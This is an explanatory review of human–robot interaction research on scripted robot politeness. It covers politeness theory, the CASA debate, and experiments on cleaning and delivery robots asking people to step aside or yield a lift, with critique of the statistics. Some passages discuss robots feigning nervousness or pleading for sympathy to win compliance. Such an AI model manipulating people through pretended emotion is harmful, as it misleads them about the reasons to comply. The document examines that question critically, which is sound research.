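# Scripted Politeness in Robots and Its Effects on Compliance, Trust and Blame

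## What robot politeness is and why it might move people

Scripted politeness is courteous wording that a designer or company chose in advance for a machine to say in a given situation. For example, a delivery robot might say "Excuse me" on a pavement, or a robot might apologise for dropping a cup. Researchers in human–robot interaction test how such phrases affect whether people step aside, what they think of the robot afterwards, and whom they hold responsible when something goes wrong. The results so far are mixed, as Babel, Kraus and Baumann noted in their review of earlier work on robots' requests in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (2021).

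Suppose a cleaning robot in a railway station needs to cross a patch of floor where a traveller stands reading the departures board. The robot can wait, drive round, or say either "Let me go first!" or "Would you please let me go first?" Both sentences ask the traveller to step aside. In an experiment that Babel and colleagues describe, a small robot negotiated the right of way at a door without words, and people yielded in only half of the encounters; some of them wanted a spoken request. So someone at the manufacturer has to write a line long before the robot meets the traveller, without knowing who the traveller will be.

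### The weight of a request

Most research on polite robots has adopted the account that the linguists Brown and Levinson gave in *Politeness* (1987), which rests on the idea of face. Positive face is the regard a person wants from others, and negative face is the freedom from imposition a person wants to keep. An utterance that puts either at risk is a face-threatening act. Criticism threatens positive face. A request threatens negative face, because the hearer must either do something for the speaker or refuse. The robot's request put the traveller at the departures board in this position.

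How much politeness a request needs depends, on this account, on a sum. Lumer and Buschmeier (2022), in *Perception of Power and Distance in Human-Human and Human-Robot Role-Based Relations*, reproduce it:

W(x) = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R(x)

S is the speaker, H the hearer and x the act. D is the social distance between them, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition, which varies with situation and culture. W is the "weightiness" of the act, and the heavier the act, the more careful the wording should be. Because the terms are added together, a small favour asked of a stranger can weigh as much as a large one asked of a friend. For example, using invented scores from 1 to 5, a robot that asks a stranger to take one step might face a distance of 4, a power of 3 and an imposition of 1, for a total of 8. If it also asks the stranger to shift three suitcases, the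 imposition rises to 4 and the total to 11.

Dimitrova-Galaczi's *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* illustrates the available forms with a request to wash the dishes. The last column shows the robot's request in the same forms.

| Form | The dishes | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bald, with no softening | "Wash the dishes" | "Let me go first!" |
| Positive politeness, which stresses solidarity | "How about washing the dishes for us?" | "Shall we get this floor clean together?" |
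| Negative politeness, which stresses the hearer's freedom | "Could you do the dishes?" | "Would you please let me go first?" |
| Off record, a hint | "I wonder if we have any clean dishes." | "This part of the floor still needs cleaning." |

The threat to the hearer's face shrinks from the top row to the bottom, and making no request is safest. Positive politeness ranks as riskier than negative politeness because it presumes a closeness that the hearer may not feel. This is a good reason not to use it in a machine that the traveller has never met. One experiment, in which a humanoid robot reminded busy people to take their medication, supports this. *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2022) reports that the results favoured negative politeness, alone or mixed with positive, and counted against positive politeness by itself.

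The hint may fail in a station, because the traveller can agree that the floor is dirty and stay put. Lakoff (1973), in *The logic of politeness*, described a conflict between two rules of speech, "Be clear" and "Be polite", and held that politeness usually wins. She divided politeness into three rules: don't impose, give options, be friendly. Kumar and colleagues built these into a robot arm that sets a table. With none of the rules, the arm simply started. With "don't impose" alone, a screen first asked whether the user wanted the table set now. With all three, the robot introduced itself, said it would be happy to help, and offered to begin now, in one minute or in two. Across eight studies, which also used a mobile robot, people reported the most enjoyment, satisfaction and trust with the politest version. But that version also gave them control over the timing, so the results can't be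 attributed to the wording alone.

Kumar and colleagues chose Lakoff's rules because they doubted that the concept of face suits robots. They argued that it carries too much emotion for dealings with a robot, relies on speech when robots often just act, and varies strongly between cultures. They also objected that many industrial robots have no face, which takes the metaphor literally. Most of these objections concern the robot's face rather than the traveller's, and a person who has to move for a robot still gives up a little freedom.

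The cultural objection is harder to dismiss. Dimitrova-Galaczi reviews linguists who hold that Japanese politeness is less about deliberately softening what one says than about marking each person's social position. Even to say "Today is Saturday," which makes no request and threatens nobody, a Japanese speaker must choose a verb form that expresses a relationship to the hearer. A designer who writes Japanese lines for a robot must therefore decide the robot's rank relative to the customer before it makes any request.

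Pinker raises a different difficulty in *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts*. Brown and Levinson assume that people in conversation cooperate to save each other's face, but two speakers may have conflicting goals. The station is a mild example. The traveller wants to read the board, the operator wants the floor under it cleaned, and a soft phrase may benefit the operator and leave the traveller worse off.

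### Whether people treat a robot as a person

These theories describe how people talk to each other. Researchers who apply them to robots usually also rely on the claim that computers are social actors (CASA). According to Heyselaar's (2023) summary in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, people respond automatically to a machine's social cues, much as they would to a person's, without believing that the machine is a person. The proposed explanation is that human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, so praise from a computer triggers the same reaction as praise from a person. In early experiments consistent with the claim, described in *Talking body*, people rated a computer more highly when it was labelled a teammate and preferred computers that flattered them.

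In the best-known of these experiments, published by Clifford Nass and his colleagues in 1994, a computer taught students some facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. The students rated the tutor either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. People tend to judge someone more gently to their face, and the students did this with the machine. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, with ten students in each group. Heyselaar repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average rating of 5.7 on both computers.

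She suspects that the original effect came from novelty and wears off as a technology becomes familiar. She concedes that people may instead have been polite to both computers because they now assume all computers share data. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* offers some support for the familiarity explanation. It found that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer showed the effect, while older adults did, particularly those between 43 and 51. Gambino, Fox and Ratan, in *Building a Stronger CASA*, want to revise the framework rather than drop it, because people, technologies and the ways they interact have all changed. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes one such revision, in which people who spend enough time with machines develop separate habits for them and stop applying the ones they use with each other.

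The failed replication is evidence against an automatic, universal reaction. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a robot's politeness affects people than it may seem, because both experiments measured how politely people treat a machine rather than how they respond to a polite one. Someone who sees no need to be polite to a computer may still dislike taking orders from one.

Lumer and Buschmeier asked 88 German speakers to rate relationships for authority and closeness; half rated pairs of people and half rated a person with a robot. Participants gave a person more authority over a new colleague if the colleague was a robot. They rated a long-serving assistant as more distant if it was a robot, and for a long-standing colleague they showed both differences. In the formula, greater distance and a more powerful hearer give a request more weight, so a robot would owe its colleagues more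 politeness than a human in the same job.

Public roles, such as parking inspector or someone who controls admission to a restaurant, were the exception. In these roles, the ratings of robots and humans did not differ significantly, and people had little power over either. This is weak evidence that the two are equal, because each group had only 44 participants and they judged invented relationships. It does suggest that a public role can give a robot some standing. The cleaning robot in the station is harder to place, since it works in public but has none of an inspector's authority.

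### Four ways a courteous phrase could work

Suppose the traveller hears "Would you please let me go first?" and steps aside. A designer cannot tell from this alone why the phrase worked.

The courtesy may have softened the imposition. Orders can provoke reactance, the anger or resistance people feel when they think their freedom to choose is under threat. Babel and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Roubroeks and colleagues in which people reported more negative thoughts after a robot's command than after its suggestion, and the difference was larger when the robot's goal differed from their own. In Babel and colleagues' own online experiments, some commands and threats also led to reactance and fear. If courtesy works this way, it only avoids giving the traveller a reason to stay, without adding a reason to move.

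Courteous lines often carry information, as in "I have to clean here, would you please let me pass?" Babel and colleagues call this goal transparency, and cite an experiment in which very few people helped a robot that asked for help because they had not understood what it was doing. A reason can make the robot's goal clear without any courtesy. Courtesy can even make a request less clear, since a command is precise because no "please" masks it. An experimenter who compares a polite sentence that includes a reason with a blunt one that doesn't is changing both the courtesy and the information.

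Politeness may also move people through reciprocity and sympathy. Linguists at Lancaster University describe politeness as an exchange in which a speaker who protects the hearer's face is more likely to get support in return, and unreturned politeness feels unfair. Thanking people works similarly, since it rewards them for helping and may make them more willing to help again. Sympathy requires less history between speaker and hearer. Babel and colleagues mention a robot that got more compliance with its request by displaying nervousness and fear. Both explanations have a problem, because a cleaning robot gives up nothing by saying a polite phrase, and its display of nerves describes no state that the traveller could relieve by moving.

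A well-timed courtesy can also signal competence. "Excuse me" at the right moment implies that the robot has noticed the traveller and will probably avoid hitting them. Kumar and colleagues draw on an older argument that good etiquette could help people understand how an automatic system works and bring their expectations closer to what it can do. People's trust would then be calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the machine is. This works only if the phrase depends on the robot's sensors, but a recording that plays every ten seconds sounds just the same. In the table-setting studies, people trusted the politest version more, although the job and the machinery were the same throughout. This looks more like an effect of manner than a judgement of ability.

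Only some of these polite phrases inform the traveller. A true reason does, and so does an "Excuse me" that the robot says only when it has detected someone. "Would you please" informs a little, provided that the robot really will go round a person who refuses. A robot that gains sympathy by pretending to be nervous gives the traveller no information that helps them decide whether to comply, and whether this is manipulation depends on how one defines the word.

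### What the experiments measure

Studies of robot politeness often conflate different effects, such as making people like a robot and making them do what it says. In *Gender, more so than Age, Modulates Positive Perceptions of Language-Based Human-Robot Interactions*, Strait, Briggs and Scheutz had 510 people in the United States watch a video of a robot teaching a man to draw a koala. In one version the robot used praise and hedges ("a kind of large circle"), and in the other it gave the same instructions without them. On a scale from 0 to 1, viewers rated the polite robot more considerate than the direct one (0.54 against 0.46) and less controlling (0.20 against 0.25). Women, but not men, also found the polite robot more comforting. Politeness made no difference to how much viewers wanted to interact with the robot themselves. The shifts in liking were small, and the study did not test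 compliance, because viewers did not have to follow the robot's instructions.

Acceptance means approving of what the robot did. It is narrower than liking, since a traveller may find a robot charming and still think it should not have asked. Trust is a readiness to rely on the robot. Compliance is doing what it asks, but many studies record only a stated intention to comply. Stating an intention is easy for a participant, while complying could delay a real traveller who has a train to catch. In the station experiment by Babel and colleagues, acceptance was associated with politeness and trust, while compliance was associated with the power relation between the robot and the person. The experiment ran online, so even the compliance it measured did not involve physically stepping aside.

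A robot's politeness can also affect people's opinion of it and their performance differently. Kumar and colleagues describe a robot exercise trainer that people disliked for its rudeness but performed better with, probably because it challenged them. They also describe a robot receptionist whose courtesy improved people's opinion of it but not their performance when it gave them directions.

When something goes wrong, people make three further judgements, about cause, blame and legal liability. Suppose the traveller steps back at the robot's polite request, falls over a suitcase and breaks a wrist. Whether the request led to the fall is a question of cause. Whether anyone was at fault is a question of blame, and the candidates include the operator, the owner of the suitcase, the traveller and perhaps, in some people's eyes, the robot. Who must pay is a question of legal liability, and the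 law sometimes makes a company pay without finding it at fault. If the robot then says "I'm sorry, I should have warned you", the apology does not change what caused the fall. The traveller may be less angry, or may take the apology as an admission and blame the operator more, but neither reaction determines who must pay.

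## A cleaning robot asks people to step aside

Babel and colleagues ran two online experiments on what a cleaning robot should say to someone in its way. In the first, 61 people imagined being in a railway station corridor, hurrying to put several pieces of luggage into a locker and blocking the robot's path. In the second, 93 people imagined preparing food in their kitchen fifteen minutes before a party, when a robot came in to vacuum the floor. The person and the robot could not both continue, so each participant had to decide whose task came first.

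The station participants first watched short videos of three robots: a large industrial cleaning machine, a Roomba (a small, disc-shaped vacuum cleaner) and Pepper, a humanoid. For comparison, they also saw a human cleaner pushing the industrial machine. In the kitchen study, TIAGo, another humanoid, replaced the industrial machine. The human comparisons there were a domestic help and a member of the household, whom participants only imagined.

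Each experiment covered fifteen strategies, most of them spoken. The table shows seven, with participants' ratings on a scale from very bad to very good.

| Strategy | At the station | Rating | In the kitchen | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | "Would you please clear the way for me?" | Good | "Would you be so kind and would leave the kitchen for that?" | Good |
| Thanks | "Please clear the way. Thanks a lot!" | Good | "Thank you for leaving the kitchen" | Neutral |
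| Apology | "I am sorry to bother you. Please clear the way" | Good | "Please excuse the interruption, but you have to leave the kitchen for it" | Neutral |
| Plain reason | "Please clear the way, as I have to clean here" | Neutral | A warning that the kitchen won't be clean for the party | Neutral |
| Plea for sympathy | "I'm just a poor cleaner who has to do its job" | Bad | "I'm just a poor robot who has to vacuum here" | Good |
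| Command | "Step aside!" | Bad | "Leave the kitchen!" | Bad |
| Threat | "Please clear the way for me, otherwise I have to call the security service!" | Very bad | "If you do not leave the kitchen, I will go on strike" | Bad |

In other strategies, the station robot jokingly promised good weather for the next day, said "Get out of the way!" three times, or rolled forward until it touched the luggage. In the baseline, it drove up, stopped and said nothing.

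Six of the seven station lines, all but the command, include "please". Even the threat does, and the plea for sympathy ended with "Please clear the way for me". The experiment therefore compares different reasons for moving at least as much as it compares degrees of courtesy. Comparing the appeal with the command isolates courtesy best, but the appeal is also longer. Babel and colleagues concede that they could not keep sentence length constant, because polite speech takes more words.

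### How many people said they would move

After reading a line, participants said whether they would move immediately, move, move once they had finished, or not move. Babel and colleagues counted the first two answers as compliance. They had expected hostile lines to get more compliance but lower acceptance than friendly ones, because threats and pressure can win concessions in negotiations between people.

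At the station, the effect was reversed, and hostile lines got significantly less compliance than friendly ones. In one friendly strategy, the robot told people that it would thank them for moving and that others nearby would notice. In response, 86 per cent said they would move, about the same as for the apology and the thanks. In the hostile counterpart, the robot grew louder until more and more people turned to look. Here 41 per cent said they would move, in line with the other hostile strategies, and 11 per cent said they would not move at all.

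These percentages are rough. Each participant saw only five of the fifteen strategies, so about twenty people rated each one. If eight out of twenty say they would move, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent. The overall difference between friendly and hostile lines is more reliable because it pools several strategies. However, the station sample was not much like the crowd in a railway station, since 89 per cent were students, 77 per cent were women, and the average age was 24.

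Every strategy except the command got more compliance than silent waiting. This comparison favored the other strategies, because participants were told that the silent robot was waiting for them to stow their luggage, and anyone who took this at face value would finish with the luggage first. The result also doesn't fit well with the idea that courtesy produces compliance, because the threat got more compliance than silence too. Perhaps people mostly needed to know that they were supposed to move right away.

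The command's failure is harder to interpret. "Step aside!" is clear, but it gives no reason and mentions no consequence, whereas the threat at least mentions a consequence. Two participants wrote that they would obey the command but would ask the robot to be more polite. Babel and colleagues interpret outright refusals of hostile lines as reactance, which fits the earlier work on commands. However, some people may have refused because they wanted to get their luggage into the locker, not because they were angry.

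### The plea for sympathy

The study's designers expected people to like the line "I'm just a poor cleaner who has to do its job", but people at the station did not. They trusted the robot less after hearing it than after most other friendly lines, and reported more fear. Babel and colleagues suggest that the line clashes with the robot's role as a stand-in for the cleaning staff, since passers-by would find it odd if a human cleaner spoke to them so personally.

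This explanation is only partly convincing, because participants accepted the plea more readily from the human cleaner than from any of the robots. A human cleaner, unlike a robot, may really be poor and tired. In the kitchen, participants rated the plea as good but accepted it only from a member of the household.

*A Matter of Height* (2025), a paper on robot design and compliance, describes the earlier experiment, in which a robot asked people to evacuate. When the robot expressed nervousness and fear, mainly without words, people left earlier and faster. In an evacuation, fear suggests danger, which gives people a reason to hurry. The cleaning robot's self-pity gives the traveller no such reason, so the experiment is not good evidence that pleas like this one work. Whether the plea is also manipulative depends on how manipulation is defined.

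As with the plea, people at the station found the appeal, the apology and the threat more acceptable from the human cleaner than from any robot, although they gave the industrial machine as much authority as the cleaner. But they accepted the Roomba more than the others when it waited silently, rolled towards them or touched their luggage, probably because it is too small to hurt anyone.

### The same conflict at home

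People were much less willing to give way in the kitchen. One strategy there was to make a small request, that they step aside, before the real one, that they leave the room. Forty-six per cent said they would comply, the same as the average for friendly strategies. About a third refused outright when the robot used a command or a threat. Nine participants wrote that they would switch the robot off if it used a hostile line, and four wrote that they would respond to a friendly or neutral line by telling it to drive around them.

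The wording of the thanks mattered. "Thank you for leaving the kitchen" got 26 per cent, no better than the hostile lines, and people accepted it about as little. They were more accepting of "I would be very grateful if you could leave the kitchen." The first wording treats the matter as settled before the person has agreed. In Brown and Levinson's terms, it threatens the person's freedom from imposition while sounding courteous. Adding "thank you" to a request could therefore make it worse.

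Babel and colleagues attribute the lower compliance at home to ownership, arguing that people do not expect to take orders from their own vacuum cleaner, while in a station they are only guests. This is plausible, but the two studies differ in other ways. The kitchen participants were older, at 38 on average, and fewer than half were students. They also saw a partly different set of robots and faced a bigger request, since leaving the kitchen before a party is more inconvenient than stepping away from a locker. The politeness formula would predict more resistance to the bigger request even if the location made no difference. Babel and colleagues call the comparison only first evidence.

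### Approval and power

The robot's wording changed people's opinions of it far more than it changed what they said they would do. Partial eta squared measures effect size from 0 (no effect) to 1. At the station, varying the lines between friendly, neutral and hostile had a partial eta squared of 0.68 for acceptance and 0.08 for compliance. In the kitchen, the two effects were closer, at 0.33 and 0.23.

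Nothing the robot said made it more acceptable than waiting did, and the polite requests and the reasons only matched waiting. Even a courteous spoken request interrupts people, and some take it as an order. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), a study of robots that need help from passers-by, sixteen participants commented on the rudeness of spoken requests. Seven said they had felt obliged to help, and one felt that the robot was blaming him for being in its way.

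Ratings of politeness and trust together accounted for 57 to 72 per cent of the variation in acceptance at the station, depending on the type of line, and about 80 to 85 per cent in the kitchen. These figures are suspiciously high. Each participant filled in all the scales within a few minutes, and someone who dislikes a line will probably mark it down on every scale. In the kitchen, ratings of politeness and acceptance for hostile lines correlated at 0.91, so the two scales were measuring nearly the same thing.

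At the station, friendly lines got more compliance than hostile ones, but when Babel and colleagues analysed friendly, neutral and hostile lines separately, ratings of politeness did not predict compliance. A traveller who found the apology exceptionally polite was no more likely to move than one who found it fairly polite.

Perceived power did predict compliance at the station. Participants answered three questions about who had the power in the situation, who had the most control over it, and who had asserted themselves. When the robot used a hostile line, each additional point for the robot on this five-point scale was associated with four times the odds of a more compliant answer, for example four to one instead of even odds.

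The third question comes close to measuring compliance again, because a robot that people step aside for has, by definition, asserted itself. Participants also answered the question after deciding whether to move. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the questionnaire itself.

In the kitchen, the relation between perceived power and compliance was reversed. When the robot used friendly lines, each additional point of perceived power cut the odds of a more compliant answer to about a quarter. Babel and colleagues suggest that a powerful robot seems out of place to its owner. This may be right, but it is odd that the people who stayed put credited the robot with more power, including with having asserted itself. The reversal needs a direct replication before anyone uses it to design a robot.

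Station participants saw more power in a robot that used hostile lines, yet they complied with it less, so the findings also don't show that a public robot should sound powerful. The lower compliance is compatible with the correlation, which compares people who heard the same type of line. A threat may get the travellers it intimidates to comply but put off the others. If more people are put off than intimidated, a more commanding robot gets less compliance overall.

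Other experiments do not settle how much authority a robot should have, and the literature review in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) calls the results on authority mixed. In one experiment it includes, people worked with both a human and a robot, and whichever had authority influenced them more. *A Matter of Height* cites a 2021 experiment by Saunderson and Nejat in which people followed a robot's requests more willingly when it acted as a peer than as an authority figure.

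### Meeting the robot a second time

Babel's group then moved the kitchen conflict into virtual reality to observe what people did. The 57 participants, 89 per cent of them students, sorted dishes onto a shelf under time pressure. When nine dishes were left, a humanoid robot came in and said that it would like to continue cleaning. It then made a request, and made a second one if the person had not stepped aside within ten seconds. There were three types of request: an appeal, a command, and an appeal that mentioned the benefit of a clean kitchen. The researchers combined these into six sequences, such as the appeal followed by the command. A control group heard only the opening statement. Everyone went through the scene twice.

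Overall, between 40 and 60 per cent of people stepped aside, and compliance did not differ significantly between the sequences. In the first trial, the three sequences that got more than 60 per cent of people to move all contained a command, contrary to what the online studies would suggest. But each group had only seven to nine people, so one person's decision could shift the rate by more than ten percentage points. The experiment could have detected only a very large effect on compliance.

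In the first trial, people who heard a sequence that opened with a command rated the robot less acceptable, less polite and less trustworthy than people who heard one that opened with an appeal or a benefit. The gap in acceptance was large, at about one standard deviation. The comparison left out everyone who had moved at the first request, so it rests on fewer than 57 people. In the second trial, the ratings did not differ significantly. Ratings of the sequences with a command had risen slightly, and people found the requests less intense than before.

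People may have got used to the robot. Almost half said they had hesitated over their decision in the first trial but not in the second. By then they knew that the robot would clean the floor and leave, or wait beside them if they ignored it, and a blunt request from a machine they know is harmless may not bother people much. Alternatively, a smaller difference may have remained that the groups were too small to reveal. The results fit both explanations. Both trials also took place in a single laboratory visit, so they provide little evidence about what happens over weeks.

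If habituation is the right explanation, the value of courtesy depends on who uses the building. A tourist who meets the cleaning robot once is like a participant in the first trial, so a rude opening would have its full negative effect. A commuter who passes it every morning might stop noticing the wording after a few days, but might also tire of hearing the same apology from a robot that keeps getting in the way. The virtual kitchen experiment offers no evidence on this, because nobody heard the robot more than twice.

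Two longer studies suggest that attitudes can improve with repetition, at least among people who have some use for the robot. In an online study by Babel's group, 103 people interacted with a household robot six times over two sessions. Scaling down the request and thanking people who complied worked best, and trust in the robot rose over time. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind people walked with a guide robot over three weeks and increasingly agreed that it should ask others to clear the way. However, they benefited from the request, and the people who have to move might feel differently after three weeks.

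Interviews after the virtual-reality experiment suggest why wording had so little effect on compliance. Sixty-one per cent of participants thought their own task was more important than the robot's, and only 12 per cent thought the robot's was more important. Most of those who explained their decision mentioned the advantages and disadvantages of moving, or which task mattered more. Only 6 per cent mentioned how the robot had asked. These answers fit the participants' behaviour, although people do not always know what influenced them.

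The few who mentioned the wording disagreed about its effect. One woman was about to step aside, but the robot's opening command irritated her, and she moved only after its more polite second request. Another gave way because the robot seemed determined and she expected it to keep pestering her.

### Does politeness raise compliance?

The usual view is that politeness makes people more willing to step aside for a robot. The literature review in *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024) reports that people are more willing to give a polite robot priority at a lift and to let it pass in a crowd, but that findings are mixed when a robot asks people to carry out tasks of their own. Letting a robot pass usually takes only a few seconds, so a pleasant manner may be enough to persuade someone. It is less likely to be enough when the person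 has to give up something that matters to them.

Health care provides the clearest counterexample. In *The Influence of Politeness Behavior on User Compliance with Social Robots*, Lee, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2017) had a small humanoid robot called NAO give people health advice. Participants who found the robot more polite saw less benefit in following its advice, which lowered their intention to comply. Direct speech with polite gestures worked best.

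Lee and colleagues point out that less polite wording is closer to a firm recommendation, while very polite wording sounds like the casual suggestions people hear in shops. A patient who hears "Perhaps you might like to take your tablets now" could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the tablets are optional. This is less of a danger for the cleaning robot, because the traveller really is free to stay. But the experiment shows that politeness can reduce compliance by making a request seem unimportant, even if nobody takes offence. Like the two online studies, the experiment measured intentions.

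The tone of a request may also matter less than whether it suits the occasion. According to *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, experiments that simply switched a robot between a playful and a factual tone found no significant difference in how persuasive it was. Another experiment found more compliance when the robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task. If so, the joke about the weather might suit a quiet corridor but would be a bad choice beside a chemical spill. Babel and colleagues' own results on the joke are hard to use because they list it among the lines from the station that were neither effective nor accepted, but later recommend it for public places.

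The eight table-setting studies, with 203 participants, are the strongest evidence that people like polite robots, but they cannot show that politeness raises compliance. The robot was doing people a service, so there was no conflict and nothing to comply with. Most of the gain in trust came from having the robot ask permission before starting. Adding options and friendly remarks produced no significant further increase. The politest version was the choice of 76 per cent of the young adults but only 49 per cent of the older adults. Another 27 per cent of the older adults preferred the robot that simply did the job.

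Together, the experiments suggest that hostile wording lowers people's stated willingness to move, and that a polite request avoids this. There is little evidence that extra courtesy persuades someone who has a good reason to stay. The only experiment that observed people stepping aside found no effect of wording.

Babel and colleagues recommend that a public cleaning robot give a reason for its request or name a benefit, and add polite phrases. The reason may help people understand the robot without making them trust it more. *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) found that people trusted a robot more when they had more control over how a conflict with it ended, but that the robot's explanations had no significant effect on trust.

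Babel and colleagues also advise that in a crowded place the robot should check whether a person can move before it speaks. A traveller who has a disability or is blocked in by other people's suitcases may be unable to step aside, however politely the robot asks. This check requires better sensors and software, which cost the manufacturer much more than adding "please" to the script.

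## A delivery robot asks to take the lift first

A cleaning robot can drive round a traveller who won't move, but if a delivery robot and a resident want the same lift and only one of them fits, the other must wait for the next ride. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) used this conflict to test whether a polite request works better than an order, and whether what people have heard about the robot beforehand makes a difference.

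The 335 participants took part online. They were 42 years old on average, and 93 per cent had no experience with robots. They imagined living in a high-rise and waiting for the lift with heavy shopping and little time, and they watched videos filmed from that viewpoint. After the person calls the lift, a humanoid robot about 1.6 metres tall rolls up with a food delivery in a blue bag and asks to jump the queue. Participants chose between "I let the robot go first" and "I take the elevator first".

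Two practice rounds showed participants the consequences of each choice. If the robot took the lift, the participant had to sit in front of the screen for 30 seconds before the study continued. The researchers added this wait because people may overstate how willing they would be to let the robot go first when doing so doesn't inconvenience them.

### Six versions of the encounter

Each participant then went through the scene twice, first with a silent robot and then with one that spoke. Before each scene they read a short text about the robot. It said either that the robot was programmed to be submissive and would give priority to humans, or that it was programmed to be dominant and would not always do so. Before the spoken request, participants who had read the dominant version put the chance that the robot would go first at 75 per cent on average, while those who had read the submissive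 version put it at 30 per cent.

In the second scene, the robot stopped beside the lift and said either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!" Both versions then gave the same reason: "I urgently have to deliver the food before it gets cold." Participants chose whether to let it go first, then saw the robot wait or enter the lift. Its action depended on the participant's group, not their answer, so in the groups where the robot went first, it took the lift even from someone who had just refused.

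Babel and colleagues ran six of the eight possible combinations of two expectations, two wordings and two kinds of behaviour. They left out the robot that people expected to go first but that then waited, in both its polite and its commanding form, because they thought such a robot would be inefficient in real life. They also had a pre-study with 72 people, which found no significant difference in acceptance or compliance between this robot and one that people expected to wait, but a pre-study that small could have detected only a large difference. Every robot with a dominant reputation therefore went first, so the experiment did not test how people respond when such a robot turns out to be considerate.

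The table shows how many people in each group said they would let the robot go first.

| People expected the robot to | It said | It then | Silent robot | Robot that asked | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Appeal | Waited | 38% | 68% | 30 |
| Wait | Appeal | Went first | 34% | 62% | 28 |
| Go first | Appeal | Went first | 48% | 83% | 35 |
| Wait | Command | Waited | 34% | 50% | 16 |
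| Wait | Command | Went first | 34% | 56% | 22 |
| Go first | Command | Went first | 40% | 65% | 25 |

### Asking and asking politely

Willingness to yield rose 31 points, from an average of 40 per cent to 71 per cent, across the three groups that heard the appeal. It rose 21 points, from 36 to 57 per cent, across the three that heard the command. So about two thirds of the appeal's gain came even with a rude request, and the courteous wording added about 10 points. That difference was 14 points when people expected the robot to wait and it did, 10 when they expected it to go first, and 6 when they expected it to wait and it went first.

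Babel and colleagues concluded instead that the polite robot was more accepted but not more effective. They had compared the appeal with the command separately in each of the three pairs of groups and found no significant difference in any of them. Yet the appeal did better in all three pairs, and in two the difference was close to significant. The p-values for those two were 0.06 and 0.08, against the usual threshold of 0.05, and the third was 0.63. Each comparison involved fewer than 120 people, and with so few, a true difference of 14 points would fail to reach significance more than half the time.

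The hypothesis was that the appeal would be more effective whatever people expected, so it should be tested across all the groups together. Babel and colleagues ran such tests for acceptance and trust, but not for the intention to comply. The percentages and group sizes imply that about 117 of 166 people yielded to the appeal and 99 of 174 to the command. If wording had no effect, a gap this large would appear in only about one experiment in a hundred, so the data suggest that courtesy helped.

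How much the appeal helped is less certain. When the robot was silent, the appeal groups were already about 4 points more willing to yield than the command groups. That difference must be chance, because the groups had not yet been treated differently. Subtracting it from the final gap of 14 points leaves the 10 points above, and a 10-point difference is more likely to arise by chance than a 14-point one.

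### What else changed between the trials

The command's 21-point gain is harder to interpret because the silent trial always came first and no group met a silent robot twice for comparison. Some people might have been more generous at the second meeting anyway, or might have guessed that the researchers were testing whether a request worked.

The 30-second wait was meant to make agreeing a sacrifice, but its effect may have been weaker in the second trial because people had already seen what their robot did in the first. Those whose robot had taken the lift could expect to wait whatever they answered, while those whose robot had stood aside could offer to let it go first and still expect to ride. In either case, an attentive participant had little reason to think that agreeing would make them wait longer.

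The shared reason is another problem, because the experiment cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of hearing about the cold food. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) suggests that a reason can matter a great deal. In its field experiment, experimenters asked to go ahead of someone at a photocopier. When the favour was small, 60 per cent agreed to a bare request and 94 per cent to one that mentioned being in a rush. An empty reason, "because I have to make copies", was almost as effective as mentioning the rush. When the favour was bigger, 24 per cent agreed to either the bare request or the one with the empty reason, and 42 per cent agreed when the rush was mentioned.

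The robot's reason, that the food is getting cold, is most like being in a rush at the photocopier. Giving that reason added 34 points for a small favour and 18 for a big one, so the robot's reason could account for most or all of the 21 points. This is only a rough guide, because a human made the photocopier requests and each condition had few people.

The robot's stated reason may also explain why the command worked better here than at the station, where "Step aside!" got no more compliance than silence. An order is less insulting when an explanation follows it. The lift experiment therefore doesn't show that "Let me go first!" without a reason would persuade half the residents of a building.

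The silent trial by Babel and colleagues gives little evidence about whether violating expectations affects compliance, because participants stated their intention to comply before the robot moved. The trial compared two groups that expected the robot to wait. In one group it waited, and in the other it went first. Participants accepted the robot less when it went first, but the intention to comply was the same in both groups. Babel and colleagues suggest that violating expectations harms a robot's acceptance but not its effectiveness. However, both groups had seen exactly the same thing when they stated their intention, so any difference between them would have been chance.

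### Acceptance, trust and reactance

The effects on people's opinions are clearer. People accepted and trusted the polite robot more than the commanding one, reported less reactance, and found it less powerful. They also accepted and trusted the robot more when it waited than when it went first, though reactance did not differ significantly.

These effects were small. Calculated from the test statistics, partial eta squared for the effect of wording was about 0.02 for acceptance and trust, and about 0.04 for reactance. Wording had a far larger effect on acceptance at the station, perhaps because each participant there rated several lines, so the rude ones stood out against the polite. At the lift, each person heard only one request, as a resident would. The station's hostile lines also included threats, which are much worse than "Let me go first!"

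Asking could also do harm. Among people who expected the robot to wait and saw it do so, even a polite request produced more reactance than silence, and the command produced more still. A robot that is going to wait anyway may therefore do better to say nothing. The appeal improved people's opinion only when they expected the robot to go first and it did. In that group, acceptance was higher and reactance lower than in the silent trial. Perhaps people who expect a robot to push past them are pleasantly surprised when it asks.

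Politeness made almost no difference to how people reacted when they expected the robot to wait, refused to let it go first, and then watched it take the lift anyway. Their average acceptance was -1.20 if it had asked politely and -1.24 if it had given an order. Their reactance was also similar, at 5.60 and 5.48, roughly twice that of people who had agreed to yield. Those who refused may have liked the robot less to begin with, which could explain part of the gap between them and those who yielded. But they may well have been annoyed that the robot ignored their answer, since "Would you please let me go first?" implies that the listener may say no.

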